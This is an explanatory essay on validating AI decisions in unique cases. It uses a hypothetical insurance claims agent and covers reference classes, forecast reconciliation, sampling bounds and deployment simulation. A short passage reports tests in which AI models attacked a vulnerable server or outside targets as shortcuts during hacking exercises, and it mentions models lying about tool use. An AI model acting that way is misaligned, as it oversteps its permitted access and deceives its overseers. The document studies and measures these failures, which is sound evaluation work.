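# Validating AI behavior when no two decisions are alike

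## Why a good test score does not settle one decision

Validating an AI system means gathering evidence that it does its job well enough for people to rely on it. The usual evidence is a test score. Testers collect cases with known answers, run the system on them and count how often it gets the answer right. This method works best when the same situation recurs often. A machine that sorts bottles by color handles thousands of green bottles a day, so its record on them is a good guide to how it will sort the next one.

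Many AI systems now work on cases that do not recur. One recommends a treatment for a patient with a long and distinctive history, and another settles insurance claims. A software agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools over several steps, picks its next command on a computer whose files it has been changing. Nobody could have tested the system on such a case beforehand, because the case did not exist. A good score on other cases is still evidence about this one, but its strength depends on how the testers chose those cases and how this case differs from them.

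### The claims agent

Suppose an insurer plans to use an agent to handle claims. The agent reads each claim file and then pays the claim, refuses it, asks the claimant for documents or refers the case to a person. Before putting the agent to work, the insurer runs it on 2,000 past files, and experienced staff check every result by hand. The agent is wrong on 120 of them, or 6%. The insurer wants an error rate of at most 2% among the claims the agent decides, excluding those it refers.

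The figures are made up, but such products and paperwork are real. According to Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026), CLARA Analytics has launched what it calls an AI workforce for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* (2026) reports that a single corporate loss can produce thousands of pages.

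### When contexts stop repeating

A system's decision context is everything available to it when it makes a decision: the request, the history, the data and the state of its tools. For the claims agent, that means the claim form, the photographs, the policy wording, the customer's earlier claims, the correspondence, and the results of the agent's queries to the insurer's database. Two claims can involve the same type and amount of damage but require different decisions because of a letter on page 40 of one file.

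Contexts like these stop repeating because each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible combinations. Thirty such facts can combine in about a billion ways, and an insurer with 2,000 checked files has seen at most 2,000 of those combinations. Common combinations do recur because real facts are correlated, but they recur less often with each added detail.

Medical records show how little detail it takes to make a patient unique. In *Characterizing treatment pathways at scale using the OHDSI network*, Hripcsak, Ryan and colleagues (2016) drew on databases with more than 250 million patient records and followed people for three years after they began treatment for one of three common diseases. They described each patient only by the sequence of drugs prescribed. Among patients with high blood pressure, 24% had a sequence that nobody else in any of the databases shared, compared with 11%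 for depression and 10% for type 2 diabetes. With more detail, most patients become unique. *Re-identification potential of structured health data*, a German article on privacy, cites a hospital where 96% of the patients studied had a unique combination of diagnosis codes.

For software agents the context is often longer, and it changes as the agent works. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The median step had about 119,000 tokens of earlier history (a token is a word or a piece of one) and only 875 tokens of new input. The context grew at 99.6% of steps in Claude Code and 96.6% in Codex, because the result of each tool call is added to the history for the next step. Two runs that differ at one early command will therefore rarely have the same context again. Coding sessions have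 some of the longest contexts. In *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through the model marketplace OpenRouter, the average request and answer together were just over 5,400 tokens in late 2025, up from under 2,000 in late 2023.

Past cases can still be useful, because a context is unique only when described in full. Under a coarser description, cases repeat. For example, about three quarters of the diabetes patients in the study by Hripcsak and colleagues started on the same drug, metformin. Much of the variety may not matter, either, as the same researchers suspect that a good part of it reflects trial and error by doctors. So someone has to choose which features count when looking for similar cases, and different choices can give different answers. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

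### What the 6% supports

The agent made 120 errors in 2,000 test files, so it will get about 6% of new claims wrong on average if they come from the same stream. Allowing for sampling error, the long-run rate is probably between 5% and 7%, which is enough to conclude that the agent would miss the 2% target if it decided every claim. The insurer still can't tell from this rate which claims the agent will get wrong.

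Cases come from "the same stream" when they are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Suppose the insurer adds tomorrow's claim to the 2,000. If the 2,001 claims were equally likely to arrive in any order, any of them could as easily have been the new one, so the agent's record on the other 2,000 is a fair guide to it. The claims don't have to be similar. A claim for a cracked phone and one for a burnt warehouse can be exchangeable, as long as a claim's place in the queue carries no information about which of the two it is.

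The insurer would come close to this by picking its test files at random from all recent claims. If it picked only closed files, the test would include few hard cases, because disputed claims stay open longest. Those cases would still come up later in use.

Assuming exchangeability means treating tomorrow's claim as one unknown claim among many. Once a claims handler opens the file and finds a warehouse fire with three overlapping policies and no inventory, 6% is no longer the obvious estimate of the agent's chance of error on that claim. Very different agents could have made the same 120 errors. Every file may have carried the same 6% risk, or 1,800 routine files may have produced 30 errors (1.7%) and 200 complicated ones the other 90 (45%). In the second case, the agent already meets the 2% target on routine claims but gets nearly half of the complicated ones wrong.

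Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, make a similar complaint about benchmarks, the standard question sets on which developers compare AI models. The model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhou and colleagues call that figure "hardly informative" about single problems, even when one is known to be very easy and another very hard. This is slightly too strong, because 79.8% is the best estimate of the model's chance of solving a problem from the set that nobody has read. But anyone deciding whether to trust the model on a particular problem can read it first and make a better estimate. Zhou and colleagues' own results support this. They rated each question on 18 scales for the abilities and knowledge it demands, and a predictor built on those ratings forecast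 success on single questions better than rival methods did, especially on benchmarks new to it.

The agent could try to supply such forecasts itself by attaching a probability to each decision. These probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, for example if the agent gives itself a 90% chance of being right on each of 500 claims and is right on 450 of them. Calibration is useful, but it too is a property of sets of cases. An agent that put 94% on every one of the 2,000 files would be perfectly calibrated, since it was right on 1,880, but its probabilities would not help anyone find the 120 it got wrong.

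### When the cases change

Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, consider a program that reads chest X-rays, catches 95% of the patients who have pneumonia and clears 90% of those who do not. They argue that a doctor cannot tell from these rates whether one flagged patient is ill. The chance that a flag is right also depends on how common pneumonia is among the patients tested. If 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the program flags 95 ill people and 90 healthy ones, so about half of its flags are right. If 500 of them have it, the same program with the same rates flags 475 ill people and 50 healthy ones, so about nine in ten flags are right.

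Distribution shift is the general name for this problem. Between testing and use, the kinds of cases that arrive change, or how they turn out changes. Suppose the insurer starts selling to small businesses, and complicated files rise from 10% of the total to 30%. With the error rates assumed above, 1.7% and 45%, the agent's overall error rate climbs from 6% to almost 15%, even though the agent hasn't changed. In the other kind of shift, the files stay the same but the right answer changes. For example, a court may rule that a common exclusion is void, so that the insurer should pay claims in June that it would have been right to refuse in March.

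Toma and Yusupov describe models that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays but relied on incidental features of the images and failed at new hospitals. They also describe image classifiers, trained on patients of mixed ages, that performed poorly on children's wrists and raised more false alarms, because growth plates make healthy bone look different. In both examples, testing on more images from the original source would not have revealed the problem.

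### Two missing facts

The insurer would like to know two things about tomorrow's claim but cannot look them up. The first is how often the agent has made a mistake in this exact context. No such frequency exists, because the context has occurred only once.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, show how serious this gap is with the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for the expected fall in blood pressure. The ranges can be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients. The paper also restates a proof that, where features vary continuously, a method that guaranteed 95% for each individual patient, whatever the data looked like, would need ranges of infinite average length. Without some assumption about how outcomes vary between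 similar patients, we cannot rule out a sudden jump at one patient's exact age and history. Evidence about a single case therefore always depends on a judgment that certain other cases are similar enough to it.

The other missing fact is the outcome of the decision not taken. Suppose the agent asks for three more receipts and the claimant gives up. The claimant may have been a fraudster who lost interest, or an honest customer who ran out of patience. To know whether asking was better than paying, the insurer would have to see what would have happened if it had paid the same claimant on the same day.

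Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Write Y_t(u) for the outcome that a person or thing u would have under one action, t, and Y_c(u) for the outcome under the alternative, c. The effect of choosing t over c is the difference:

Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

Nobody can observe both terms for the same u.

Holland describes two ways around the problem, and both rely on assumptions that nobody can test. The first is to assume that the unit u stays the same from one trial to the next. A person who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on concludes that the switch did it, which is reasonable unless the lamp has been flickering by itself. The second is to estimate an average effect instead of a single one. An insurer could ask some claimants for receipts and pay others at once, preferably choosing at random, and then compare the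 two groups. The average can be far from the effect on any one claim. If asking for receipts saves the insurer $400 on half of its claims and costs it $400 on the other half, the average effect is zero even though the request makes a $400 difference on every claim.

How much each gap hurts depends on what the system does. A plain prediction, such as an estimate of a repair bill, suffers only from the first. The bill arrives whatever the estimate was, and anyone can compare the two. (This fails once the prediction steers the decision. If the agent refuses every claim it rates as fraudulent, the insurer may never learn which of them were honest.)

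Medical treatment has both gaps. Nobody has treated this exact patient before, and giving the patient one drug does not show what the other would have done. If the condition is chronic and stable, a doctor can narrow the second gap by alternating the drugs in one patient, as in an N-of-1 trial. This is the same method as in the light switch example, and it relies on the same assumption. Doctors cannot use it for surgery that removes an organ.

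Which gaps matter for an agent's actions depends on the standard used to judge them. Where the right decision follows from the file and the policy, a checker can mark the agent wrong without knowing what the other decision would have led to, so only the first gap matters. The insurer's 120 errors are of this kind. If the insurer also cares about consequences, such as lawsuits or customers who leave, both gaps matter. Unlike a doctor, an engineer can save the state of a computer, let the agent take one action, then restore the saved state and try the other. That comes close to making the light-switch assumption true by construction, but only if everything that matters is inside the machine, and the claimant is outside it.

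Validation therefore starts with an exact written statement of what the insurer claims about a single case. The insurer then samples the situations the agent will face. Next comes evidence from the case itself, through repeated treatment of one patient or repeated runs of a system on one file, and then from groups of similar cases. With these results, the insurer can attach an error guarantee to each output and decide when the agent should decline. Conformal prediction, for instance, provides such a guarantee by turning predictions into ranges that contain the truth at a chosen rate. The last steps are to check single decisions on their merits and to follow agents whose early steps change the conditions for later ones.

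## Stating what is claimed about a single case

Suppose the insurer's project manager reports that "the agent is reliable on water-damage claims". No evidence could prove this wrong, because the sentence gives no error rate and does not define an error. It also leaves open whether the manager means such claims in general or the one that arrived this morning, from a customer named Ortega with a burst pipe. The first task in validation is to replace the sentence with a statement that evidence could contradict. It could mean any of these:

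- Of all the claims it decides, the agent gets at most 2% wrong.
- Of the household water-damage claims it decides, the agent gets at most 2% wrong.
- The agent was right to pay the Ortega claim.

Supporting the statement about all decisions requires checking a random sample of them. If the agent makes no mistakes on 149 randomly chosen claims, the insurer can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 2%, because an agent with a 2% error rate would handle 149 claims without a mistake less than 5% of the time (0.98^149 ≈ 0.049). Each error in the sample raises the number of claims required.

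The statement about water damage needs just as many checked decisions from that group alone, which is hard to achieve for small groups. A type of claim that makes up 1% of all claims will appear about 20 times in 2,000 files, and finding no errors in those 20 doesn't rule out an error rate of 13%.

The statement about Ortega is either true or false and does not include a rate. The evidence is the policy wording, the photographs and the plumber's invoice in the file. The agent's record on other claims can make the statement more or less likely but cannot settle it. People often obscure this by saying there is "a 97% chance" that the agent is right about Ortega. That sounds like a fact about one file, but the number comes from other files that someone selected.

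### Which other cases count

The Ortega claim is for household water damage, it is for $26,000, and it is the customer's first. Suppose the insurer's 2,000 checked files break down like this:

| Class containing the Ortega claim | Files | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 2,000 | 120 | 6% |
| Household water damage | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| Over $20,000 | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| Customer's first claim | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
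| Water damage over $20,000 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Water damage over $20,000, first claim | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Every row is a correct count, and the rates run from 0% to 20%. The natural rule of using the narrowest class with enough files does not settle which rate to use, because water damage and claims over $20,000 both have enough files and neither class contains the other. Their overlap has only ten files, and one error in ten is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

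The logician John Venn described this reference class problem in 1866. He wrote that any individual has "an indefinite number of properties" and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes (quoted in Stern, 2010, *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*). *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) credits the philosopher Hans Reichenbach with the standard wording, from 1949.

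Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions, not just those that define probability as frequency. He divides the problem into two questions. The metaphysical question is what the probability of an error on the Ortega claim really is. Hájek dissolves it by treating all probabilities as conditional, so 3% given water damage and 20% given the amount can both be true. The epistemological question is which of them to rely on, and Hájek concedes that it remains. The insurer must answer it to decide whether to let the agent pay.

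*Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes how a US court faced this problem too, when sentencing Charles Shonubi, who had flown into New York's JFK airport with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. The court needed to know how much heroin he had smuggled in total, over what may have been eight trips. A government statistician estimated the amount using data on other Nigerian smugglers caught at JFK in the same period. But Shonubi was also a smuggler living in New Jersey and a toll booth operator, and each of those classes would have given a different figure.

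### Good models that disagree

Stern argues that a statistical model still depends on the choice of a class, though combining many features hides that choice. The best evidence comes from a 1995 study by Lemeshow, Klar and Teres, who applied two models of death in intensive care to 11,320 patients. The models were similar in calibration, which was good, and in how well they separated patients who died from those who survived. The average difference between their forecasts was only one percentage point. Yet the two forecasts were more than 20 points apart for 19.8% of patients, and between 10 and 20 points apart for another 19.1%. The models used 12 and 13 risk factors, with only three in common.

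Such differences can change treatment. Chang and colleagues cite a comparison of three validated scores for heart disease risk. For at least 60% of the people who might receive aspirin, the advice depended on which score the doctor used.

Stern shows why this can happen with an example of six patients. Patients 1, 2 and 3 will die, and patients 4, 5 and 6 will survive. A model sorts them into a high-risk group of three, two of whom die, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom dies. There are nine ways to do this, all equally calibrated and equally good at separating the patients, but no patient is in the same group in all nine. Stern concludes that people should think of a risk model as sorting a population and not expect it to pinpoint any one person's risk.

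The example shows that the usual checks cannot single out one model, but it does not rule out improving the models. Suppose one model flags patients 1, 2 and 4, and another flags 1, 3 and 5. Patient 1, the only one both models flag, dies, and patient 6, the only one neither flags, survives. Six patients are too few to learn from, but in a large sample a disagreement like this would be useful information.

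### Whether an individual risk exists

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) divides theories of probability into group-based and individual-based ones. Group-based theories start from frequencies, so they treat the 3% for water damage as a fact about 400 files. It carries over to the Ortega claim only if that claim is exchangeable with the other 400. This requires that the insurer know nothing else relevant about the claim, but the insurer usually does.

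Dawid sees no clear reason why the rate should settle down as the description becomes more detailed, and little evidence that it does, since the matching cases run out first. Even with unlimited data, one would still have to choose which cases to use. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. One could use Karl's failure rate in other exams or the other students' failure rate in statistics. Both are defensible, but they will usually differ, and neither takes account of everything known.

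Individual-based theories start from a forecast for each case and use frequencies to test it. Suppose it rains every other day and a forecaster always announces a 50% chance. The forecaster passes the crudest test, because it rains on half of all days, but fails a test restricted to odd-numbered days, which are either all rainy or all dry. Dawid's strictest test covers every subset of days that could be picked out using the forecaster's information. Dawid proved in the 1980s that the forecasts of any two forecasters who have the same information and pass this test must converge as the number of cases grows without limit.

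This comes close to defining a correct individual forecast, but it has three limitations. Because the result holds only in the limit, one could change the forecasts for any finite number of cases, including Ortega's, and still pass. No method can guarantee forecasts that pass for every possible set of outcomes. The correct forecasts also depend on the information used, so they would be different for a forecaster who had read more of the file. Dawid writes of objective individual risks that "there are no such things", but would still give some weight to a forecaster whose earlier numbers had passed tests.

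Other philosophers disagree about what the number means. Followers of Karl Popper hold that a single case has a real physical tendency to turn out one way or the other. Others treat a patient's risk as the doctor's degree of belief. Devanesan replies that this does not remove the difficulty, because a rational belief must be based on evidence, and the evidence comes from classes of cases. If doctors know how each of two drugs works alone but not how they interact, they have no rational way to set a probability for a patient who takes both.

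*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which selects some features of a situation and turns them into a number. Höltgen therefore denies that the reference class problem is a real problem, because one can choose a method expected to be calibrated on the sets of cases one cares about. This is good practical advice, but the insurer still has to name those sets, and it should do so in its written statement before it sees any results.

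### Making two models agree

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, get a form of agreement from a finite amount of data. Suppose two teams at the insurer have each built a model that forecasts, for every claim, the chance that the agent gets it wrong. The teams agree that a gap of more than 10 percentage points is a real disagreement and that they can live with such gaps on up to 5% of claims. They draw 2,000 new claims at random, have staff check the agent's decisions, and then work in a loop:

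1. They list the claims on which the forecasts differ by more than 10 points. If these make up less than 5% of the total, they stop. Suppose there are 300, or 15%.
2. They split the list according to which model gives the higher forecast. Suppose model A is higher on 200 claims, with an average of 30% against model B's 10%.
3. They count the agent's actual errors on those 200 claims. The averages are 20 points apart, so whatever the count, at least one model must be off by 10 points or more. Suppose there are 24 errors, or 12%. Model A is off by 18 points and model B by 2.
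4. They lower model A's forecasts on those 200 claims by 18 points and go back to the start. (If several such mismatches turn up, they correct the largest first, counting both the size of the gap and the number of claims.)

The loop has to end because every correction makes a model more accurate. Roth and colleagues measure accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an error counts as 1 and a correct decision as 0. Lower is better. Moving a model's forecasts by the measured gap Δ, on a share μ of all cases, lowers its score by exactly

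μ × Δ²

In the example this is 0.1 × 0.18², or 0.00324. Each correction lowers the score by at least a fixed amount, and the score can't go below zero, so the teams must eventually run out of corrections. They stop only when the models agree to within 10 points on more than 95% of the sampled claims.

This works only if both teams accept the same data as a fair random sample of the claims they care about, and neither has used it to build a model. They also have to accept the corrections, even when their original method could not have built the corrected model.

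The remaining condition is enough data. Roth and colleagues call the requirement "remarkably small" because it does not depend on how complex the models are, but it rises steeply with the level of agreement the teams want. The number of cases needed to ensure that the models differ by more than ε on at most a fraction 2α of future claims is proportional to 1/(α³ε²). With α at 5% and ε at 10 points, that is 800,000, before constants and logarithmic factors that raise it further. With only 2,000 cases, the insurer can still run the loop and may well end up with better models, but the proof does not ensure that the agreement will carry over to new claims.

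Even with enough data, the models may agree and still be wrong. Roth and colleagues compare a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God picked the rainy days at random before time began. No one could ever tell the two apart from rainfall records. The procedure also leaves some people about whom the models still disagree. Roth and colleagues suggest referring these cases to a panel of experts or giving the person the benefit of the doubt, which is practical because there are few of them. The insurer could have the agent refer such claims to staff.

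Chang and colleagues apply the same loop to estimates of treatment effects and present it as a solution to the reference class problem. Roth and colleagues themselves say only that it removes the problem's "practical bite", which is more accurate because the loop can bring two forecasts for Ortega together without showing that either is right.

### Testing forecasts against simulated outcomes

Reconciliation needs two models. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, propose a test for one. It treats the model's forecasts as a recipe for making up outcomes and asks whether anyone can tell these from real ones. If the model gives a claim a 6% chance of error, a computer marks that claim "error" with probability 6% and "correct" otherwise. An examiner then applies a fixed rule, A, that flags some combinations of file and outcome. The model passes if, for every rule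 in an agreed collection, the flagging rates are almost the same:

| Pr[A flags a file with its real outcome] − Pr[A flags a file with its simulated outcome] | ≤ ε

A model that forecasts 6% for every claim is calibrated but doesn't help find the errors. If the 200 complicated files again account for 90 of the 120 errors, a rule that flags complicated files marked "error" will flag 4.5% of the files with real outcomes and about 0.6% with simulated ones, so the model fails by almost four percentage points.

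The strictness of the test depends on what the examiner can see. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that forecasts five-year survival. The board might see only patient files and outcomes, or also the forecast for each patient. It might also be able to query the program about other patients, or even read its code. When the board sees the forecasts, passing is roughly equivalent to multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within many overlapping groups. Passing can be far harder if the board can also make queries. Under plausible assumptions about how hard certain computations are, in some situations no program of reasonable size could pass even quick checks. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least be able to query a system, because past predictions alone allow only weaker tests. An insurer that buys its agent should ask the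 vendor for permission to query it.

If the forecasts pass, the data can support only the conclusion that none of the agreed rules exposes them as wrong. The forecasts may still differ from the true probabilities. Suppose the agent is certain to be wrong on half of all claims and certain to be right on the rest, and no feasible rule can tell which are which. A forecast of 50% for every claim would pass, even though the true probability of error on each claim is either 0% or 100%.

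### Whether frequencies matter in a unique case

All these methods use many cases, so Ortega might object that statistics about other people's claims don't apply to this one. Dawid discusses a version of this objection that Hart, Michie and Cooke raised in 2007 against tools for predicting violence. In their example, a player draws a card and wins unless it is a diamond. Over 10,000 draws, they put the player's share of wins between 74% and 76%. For a single draw they calculate a range of 12% to 99%, and conclude that the player cannot be highly confident of winning or losing. Dawid answers that the share of wins in one draw can only be 0% or 100%, so the range is meaningless, though the chance of winning is still 75%.

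The psychologists William Grove and Paul Meehl answered the objection with a thought experiment. A prisoner has to play Russian roulette once and may choose between two revolvers. One has a bullet in one of its six chambers and the other has bullets in five. With only one round, there is no long run in which to observe the frequencies. Everyone would still choose the revolver with one bullet.

This is a good answer. The choice of revolver clearly matters, and it could not matter if frequencies were irrelevant to a single trial. Höltgen is more cautious and prefers to justify policies rather than single acts, but accepts that a good record gives at least some reason to trust the next forecast. For rare, grave decisions, Höltgen suggests taking less risk. However, the revolvers are an easy case, because the prisoner knows only how many bullets each one holds. The insurer has six different rates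 for the Ortega claim, and the thought experiment shows that the insurer should go by a frequency but not which one.

Meehl had also described, in a 1954 book, when to set a frequency aside. In his example, a formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody would stick with the formula, because a broken leg is too rare to have played a part in it and almost certainly rules out the trip. This fits Dawid's view that someone with more detailed information should use it rather than a cruder average. The new prediction still relies on a frequency, since we know without a study that people who have just broken a leg rarely go to the cinema that evening.

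In the Ortega file, the equivalent of the broken leg might be a letter on page 40 in which the customer withdraws the claim. Paying would then be wrong, however good the agent's record on water damage. A handler's feeling that the invoice looks odd is much weaker evidence. Experts tend to see such exceptions too often, and Dawid cites Meehl's book as a warning that clinicians' confident judgments can be far from valid. The insurer can check its own staff by evaluating their overrides as a class. If handlers overrule the agent on 50 claims and a later review finds that the agent was right on 30, they have reversed 30 correct decisions and fixed at most 20 wrong ones.

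### Writing the statement down

The insurer can now replace "reliable on water-damage claims" with a testable claim. It should name the groups before looking at the results, because someone choosing them afterwards can usually find one where the agent looks good. The confidence level describes the test, not the agent's chance of being right about Ortega. To claim that the Ortega decision was correct, the insurer needs a separate statement with reasons from the file.

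| Part | What to specify | Example for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Which cases, from what source and period | Household claims received in 2027 that the agent decides without referring them |
| Error | Who judges, and by what standard | Two experienced handlers who have not seen the agent's decision agree that the policy required a different one |
| Tolerated rate | The limit overall and in each named group | 2% overall; 4% for water damage; 4% for claims over $20,000 |
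| Confidence | How often the test may pass an agent that exceeds a limit | 95%, so such an agent passes at most one time in 20 |
| Lapse | Which changes make the evidence out of date | A new model version or policy wording, a relevant court ruling, claims over $20,000 rising above 10% of the total, or the end of 2027 |

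## Sampling the situations the system will meet

The insurer's written statement is about household claims received in 2027, which do not exist yet. The insurer can still gather evidence for it, because estimating an average does not require any claim to occur twice. Similarly, no two voters are alike, but a poll of 1,000 voters picked at random usually comes within a few percentage points of the result for the whole electorate.

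If the agent would decide 6% of all claims wrongly, a random sample of 1,000 claims will include about 60 of those. The variety among claims doesn't bias the sample, because random sampling reproduces it. If a tenth of all claims are complicated, about a tenth of the sample will be too, and the same is true of features nobody has thought to record.

The sample has to be truly random, so the insurer lists every claim it received in the past year, including those still open, and has a computer pick from the list. Staff then remove anything from each chosen file that the agent wouldn't have had when deciding, since a later letter could reveal the answer.

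The insurer may also sample some kinds of claim more heavily than they occur, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Claims over $20,000 make up 7.5% of its files. Suppose it checks 500 of these and 500 smaller ones, and finds 100 errors among the large claims and 24 among the smaller ones. The raw error rate of 12.4% is too high because large claims make up half the sample. Weighting each group by its share of the files gives 0.075 × 20% + 0.925 × 4.8%, or about 5.9%.

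### What different test cases can estimate

Testers also write scenarios by hand and use adversarial prompts, which are inputs chosen or designed to make a system fail. These methods are useful, but they can't replace a random sample.

| Source of cases | What it can estimate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of real use | How often the system fails in ordinary use | Failures too rare to turn up in the sample |
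| Hand-written scenarios | How the system handles a chosen situation, even one that has never occurred | How often that situation will arise |
| Adversarial prompts | Whether someone who tries to make the system fail can do so | How often it fails when nobody is trying |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, warns that error rates on its challenging prompts do not represent average traffic. OpenAI built that test set from real conversations that its earlier models had handled badly. In a hand-written test, the company placed a vulnerable server next to a very hard hacking exercise to see whether a model would attack the server as a shortcut. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is good evidence that Astra is less likely to take such shortcuts, but the 55.4% does not show how often Sol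 attacks servers in normal use, where the opportunity may rarely arise.

Rates from hand-written scenarios also depend on the wording. The same report describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Astra worked on simulated hacking challenges. It attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The model's rate in actual use depends on how often users write each kind of instruction, so neither figure measures it.

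Searching for the worst possible prompt has a similar weakness. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss others by trying the wrong prompts. A forged invoice written by a security expert would show whether fraud can get past the claims agent, but the insurer would need a random sample to learn how much gets through.

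### What a clean sample supports

The earlier calculation, in which 149 claims without a mistake supported an error rate below 2%, works for any number of cases. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly drawn decisions are all right is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this happens only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, the exact bound is close to 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. With 150 clean claim files, the exact bound is 1.98% and 3/n gives 2%.

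Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the shortcut to surgeons, some of whom were reporting operations with no complications. They credited it to the statistician Hanley and advised using it when there are more than 30 cases. By this rule, a surgeon who has had no complications in 50 operations cannot rule out a complication rate of 6%.

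The same formula shows how many cases it takes to find a rare failure. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) notes that its sample of 100,000 cases has a 95% chance of containing at least one instance of a failure that occurs 3 times in 100,000. For very small rates, the number of cases needed becomes impractical, a point *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces to 1993 work on software reliability. To show that its agent pays an impostor less than once in a million claims, the insurer would need three million clean files, which would take 30 years to collect at 100,000 claims a year.

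### Deciding when to stop

The bound is valid only if the insurer fixes the number of files in advance. An agent with a 3% error rate will eventually get 149 claims in a row right, so an insurer that keeps testing until this happens will approve it.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for bounding the chance that the next test case will reveal a new kind of failure. Testers can look at the result after every case and stop whenever they like. Developers care about this chance because they can often fix or prepare for the kinds of failure they already know.

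A simplified version works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each claim that the chance of a new kind of error is below 2%. A claim with no new kind of error multiplies the money by 1.02, and a claim with one multiplies it by 0.02. If the chance is really 2% or more, the bets are fair at best, and the probability that the money ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. The insurer can therefore stop once the money reaches $20. This takes 152 claims if no new kind of error turns up, and each new kind adds almost 200 claims. Because the early cases usually reveal many new kinds, Li and colleagues spread the money over bets of different sizes that start at different times.

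They tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures an AI model had sorted into 538 kinds. Testers would have needed 3,045 sessions on average before they could stop with the chance of a new kind of failure below 10%. That is a lot of testing for a loose limit, and it suggests that agents fail in many different ways, each of them uncommon.

### Why related files count for less

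These calculations also assume the cases are independent. Suppose the 150 clean files come from 15 apartment buildings, each with ten claims after a single burst pipe. The ten claims share a cause, a plumber and probably a policy wording, so an agent that gets one right will probably get the other nine right. In the extreme case where the agent gets either all ten right or all ten wrong in each building, the insurer has only 15 independent cases, and the upper bound rises from 2% to 18%.

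Survey statisticians have a formula for the cases in between. If files come in groups of m and the correlation between outcomes within a group is ρ, then n files are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten files per building and a correlation of 0.5, the 150 files are worth about 27, and the bound is roughly 10%. Drawing at random from the whole year's claims largely avoids the problem, since few of the 150 would then come from the same building. It does not help with causes that affect the whole year, such as a single flood season.

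Published safety results often leave the number of independent cases unclear. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero failure counts reported by AI developers. One figure from OpenAI came from repeated runs on a single task, and one from Anthropic counted tasks the model attempted up to 30 times each. Repeated runs provide information about the task being repeated, but they cannot replace a sample of different tasks. A reported 0% without the number of cases is even weaker evidence, because it may be a small rate rounded down.

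### Rehearsing a release

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which applies random sampling to a model that nobody has used yet. It borrows the situations from the users of the previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The developers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix, and delete the rest.
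2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each kind, old or new, the developers settle the instructions for an AI grader and then freeze them. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders go through real conversations with the new model, and the developers compare the results with the forecast.

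Without the freeze, a change in the graders could cause a gap between forecast and outcome. An insurer could do much the same by running a new version of its agent on last month's files.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out business customers and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to lies about using a tool. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release and revised them afterwards, having improved the simulation but not yet looked at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

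The first test was whether the simulation could predict if a kind of misbehavior would become more or less common. The comparison with challenging prompts covered only categories of forbidden content, for which OpenAI had such prompts. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the challenging prompts 7 times. For example, the prompts drew no extremist content from any of the models, so they gave no warning of the more than fivefold rise in its real rate between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

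That result somewhat overstates how well the method works, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the score was 20 to 16. Only four of the 13 large changes were in GPT-5.4, the only release whose outcomes the forecasters had not seen.

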